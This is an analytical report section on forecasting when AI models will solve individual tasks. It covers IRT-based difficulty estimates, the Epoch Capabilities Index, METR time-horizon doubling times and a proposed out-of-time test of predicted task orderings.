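Suppose two tasks differ in difficulty by 0.3 units, as A and B do, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71. The chance that the estimates are in the right order is

Φ(0.3/0.71) = 66%,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how this chance depends on the gap and on the precision of the estimates:

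| Gap in difficulty | Standard error 0.5 | Standard error 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 66% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 96% |
| 1.0 | 92% | over 99% |

Paquin and Jain's fits to 500 models had a standard error of about 0.2 on MMLU. The standard error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so it would be about 0.5 for a similar benchmark with 80 models. Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 80.

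The errors may not be independent. If something makes both tasks look too hard, such as a poor link between two benchmarks, the shared part of the error cancels when we compare them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the chance of ordering the tasks correctly rises from 66% to 73%. Drift lowers the chance to 62% if each task's difficulty also shifts at random by about 0.5 units before the next generation of models arrives.

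### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The date formula needs a value for g, and measuring it requires a scale of ability that covers several years. Single benchmarks rarely last that long, because models soon reach the maximum score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It is essentially IRT with whole benchmarks in place of items. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, uses the formula

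score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the 2PL formula with an average score in place of the chance of solving one item. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise quickly from near zero to near 100%.

The paper fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Each model had results on at least four benchmarks, which links the benchmarks to one another. The fit minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. To fix the scale's zero and unit, the paper set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

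The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This estimate depends little on the choice of benchmarks. When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random subset of benchmarks each time, the median trend was 0.54 units a year.

The published index uses a different scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. One unit in the paper equals about 24 points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates a trend of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering.

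The trend line gives a score of 170 for 1 January 2027, and the 90% prediction interval for a new record-setting model runs from 166 to 176. At 14 points a year, that interval spans almost nine months of progress. Current ability is also uncertain. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in the data, 162.5, but its 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress.

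The straight line also hides that the best available ability rises in steps. Thirteen reasoning models each set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average. From 9 June until the data end, no model beat Claude Fable 5, though the trend line rose about three points. The same new model will therefore often be the first to solve tasks whose predicted dates are a few weeks apart.

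### How well trends in ability have predicted later models

One way to test a trend is to fit it to earlier models and compare its predictions with later models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this with a cutoff at the start of September 2024, a date chosen as a hard case. The trend slightly underestimated the next year's models, probably because of the spread of reasoning models.

In the full dataset, the best-fitting breakpoint in the trend is April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A benchmark one unit beyond the best model's ability would be 2.8 years away at the old rate and about 1.5 years away at the new one. The paper's simulations suggest that its method would usually detect a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months if all models sped up. But the method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the growth rate stayed the same,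 so it cannot quickly establish whether the rate has changed.

In a broader test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of ability. For each measure, the researchers fitted the curves to the early models, predicted all later ones, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their errors on models released within six months of the last one in the fit.

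On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. This supports using the recent growth rate, but a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known that a new line was about to begin. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the test does not determine the future rate.

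The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on work under such limits, but notes that the data include only about a year of models from before the change. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. If growth rates differ between kinds of work, a forecaster needs a separate g for each.

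*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. The best one used the same two steps as the date formula. It predicted a measure of general ability from a model's release date with a straight line, then converted that ability into a score with an S-shaped curve. A method based on ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, came a close second. All six methods predict scores on whole benchmarks, so their success does not show that anyone can predict when AI will solve a particular task.

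### What the index cannot tell about single tasks

Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark. It may have an even chance of solving each task, or it may always solve half of them and never solve the rest. In the first case, a small gain in ability could raise its chance on every task to 80% at about the same time, while in the second, the unsolved half could take years. The ECI uses only the average score, so it treats the two cases alike.

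Its slope cannot distinguish these cases either, because the average score rises slowly both when the tasks differ widely in difficulty and when each task's own curve is flat. The paper describes an item-level version as a promising next step.

Even for whole benchmarks, dates calculated from the index can be too late. According to the paper, its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high, because few models have done well on those benchmarks and most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

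The model with the highest index is also not always the best at a particular kind of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, so a forecast for a coding task should use the software engineering trend, although this still gives only one difficulty for each benchmark rather than one for each task.

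### Doubling times and longer tasks

Human time gives each task its own position on a scale, and the growth of the 50% time horizon supplies the trend. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every D months, METR's curve gives the date for a task of length L as

t = D × (log₂(L/h₀) + ln(q/(1 − q))/β).

This is the date formula again, with ability measured in doublings of the horizon and one slope β for all tasks. A task ten times as long as another is solved log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings later. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% takes another 2.3 doublings at METR's average slope of 0.6.

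| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Wait for tasks ten times as long | Wait from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's January 2026 series, models since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 7 months |
| Conversion from the ECI | 4 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| BRIDGE | 6 months | 20 months | 14 months |
| METR's long series, models since 2019 | 207 days | 23 months | 16 months |

The ECI row comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which found that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's horizon well (R² = 0.85). Under its conversion formula, a capability gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year. That is a doubling about every four months, though the paper's main text gives five months.

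Much of the spread comes from the choice of years. The 207-day figure averages over the slower progress before 2024, while the 89-day figure covers only the faster period since then. The 89-day figure is also based on fewer models and predates METR's March 2026 correction. That correction shortened some recent horizons, so the corrected doubling time is probably somewhat longer.

In BRIDGE, Liu and colleagues reach a six-month doubling time by a different method. They take the model with the highest estimated ability in each two-month period and convert that ability into human time using the line they fitted to METR's tasks. Each unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26, so a doubling every six months means ability rises by about 1.7 units a year.

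That fit predicts human time from difficulty, which may explain part of the difference from the faster estimates. Predicting difficulty from human time instead would make the line steeper by a factor of 1/0.81 on the same graph, and the same growth in ability would then double the horizon about every 4.9 months. BRIDGE also estimates ability from a wider mix of benchmarks, on which progress may have been slower or faster than on METR's tasks.

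For programming tasks, a doubling time of about four months is a reasonable central estimate, because the evidence for faster growth since 2024 is strong but the 89-day figure depends on a short series. Starting from October 2026, the horizon would reach ten times its current length around November 2027. The fastest and slowest rates in the table give August 2027 and September 2028.

These dates apply to tasks of average difficulty for their length. Many of METR's tasks in Moss's analysis are as hard as typical tasks 22 times as long. At a doubling every four months, AI would solve such a task about 18 months later than its length suggests. Even allowing for errors in the human times, uncertainty about when AI will solve a single task can be larger than the disagreement about the trend.

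### Difficulties from old models, successes of new ones

A forecast of this kind needs an out-of-time test, in which analysts estimate task difficulties from earlier models only and then check which of the remaining tasks later models solve. No published test appears to do this for individual tasks. Several studies come close, but each omits an essential part.

The closest evidence is about groups of tasks, and it comes from Kordi and colleagues' ten bins of questions and Meng and colleagues' predictions with fixed difficulties. Neither study reports how often the predicted order of two neighbouring tasks was correct.

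Krumdick and colleagues predicted results for individual items and for models outside the fit. They repeatedly divided their 65 models at random into 55 for fitting and 10 for testing. Both groups therefore contained old and new models, so the fit usually included models from the same period as the test models. The error of less than 7 percentage points on unseen benchmarks, after only 16 items, may therefore understate the error for the next generation of models. Ge and colleagues tested their method on new tasks and on a new benchmark, which is a different problem from predicting what a later model will do.

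*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) divides models by release date. It uses models from one half-year to help predict the ability of models from the next, based on written records of how they solved items that are already easy for the best models. It then compares the prediction with ability measured on harder items. Because the item difficulties were fitted to models from all periods, the paper tests how well a new model's ability can be predicted, but it cannot show whether difficulties estimated from earlier models still hold for later ones.

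*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, October 2026) tested the same models on questions from different years. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did better on more recent questions about the news but worse at predicting citations for more recent scientific papers. In both cases, results on last year's questions predicted results on this year's better than results on older questions did.

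The pattern held on average across 19 open models and 12 datasets. Using only the latest year's score reduced the typical error by about a third compared with averaging the scores from all earlier years. On LiveCodeBench, the error in predicting a model's score on next month's problems was more than twice as large when the prediction used 12-month-old results instead of one-month-old results.

The result from Thomas and colleagues is a reason for caution about methods that learn difficulty from old tasks and apply it to new ones, because tasks of the same kind may be harder or easier for a model when they come from a different year. It does not show that the difficulty order of a fixed set of tasks changes for new models, which is what matters when forecasting what AI will solve next, because the study tested the same models on different questions.

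### The missing test

A direct test would have these steps:

1. Choose a cutoff date and estimate every task's difficulty using only models released before it. Freeze all the choices that affect the estimates, including the prior and any curve that relates difficulty to human time.
2. Keep the tasks that the best of these models solves less than half the time. Check that a correct solution would pass, and rank the tasks that no model has solved by human time or content.
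3. Record the predicted order, and a date with an interval for each task.
4. Run each later record-setting model several times per task with the same scaffold and budget, and check its successes for shortcuts.
5. Note which model first reaches 50% on each task. Keep the tasks that have not fallen, since they should rank below those that have.
6. Count how many pairs fell in the predicted order, leaving out pairs that fell to the same model.

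Suppose the predicted order is P, Q, R, S. One model solves P and R, a later one solves Q, and S remains unsolved. The pair P and R does not count, because the same model solved both. Of the other five pairs, only Q and R are in the wrong order, so the score is 80%. An analyst should also calculate this score separately for tasks of similar difficulty, and compare it with the score from ranking by human time alone.

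An analyst can score the predicted order of tasks without forecasting ability. To score the predicted dates, the analyst should calculate their errors twice, once using the predicted ability trend and once using the later models' actual abilities. If the dates are accurate only with the actual abilities, the difficulty estimates were sound and the predicted trend was wrong.

If the method ranks 66% of pairs correctly, about 40 tasks, each first solved by a different model, would usually be enough to show that it beats guessing. In practice, the same model will be the first to solve many of the tasks, so the test would need more than 40. Showing that one method beats another by a few percentage points would take many more.

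For mathematics, much of the data already exists. Epoch AI built its mathematics index by fitting a 2PL model to results on individual questions from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath. An analyst could refit the difficulties using only models released before September 2024, then compare them with the order in which later models solved the remaining questions. This would be a severe test because reasoning models arrived just afterwards, but an analyst running it now would already know the results and might choose settings that fit them. Publishing a predicted order for today's unsolved tasks would avoid that problem, but testing it would mean waiting for the next models.
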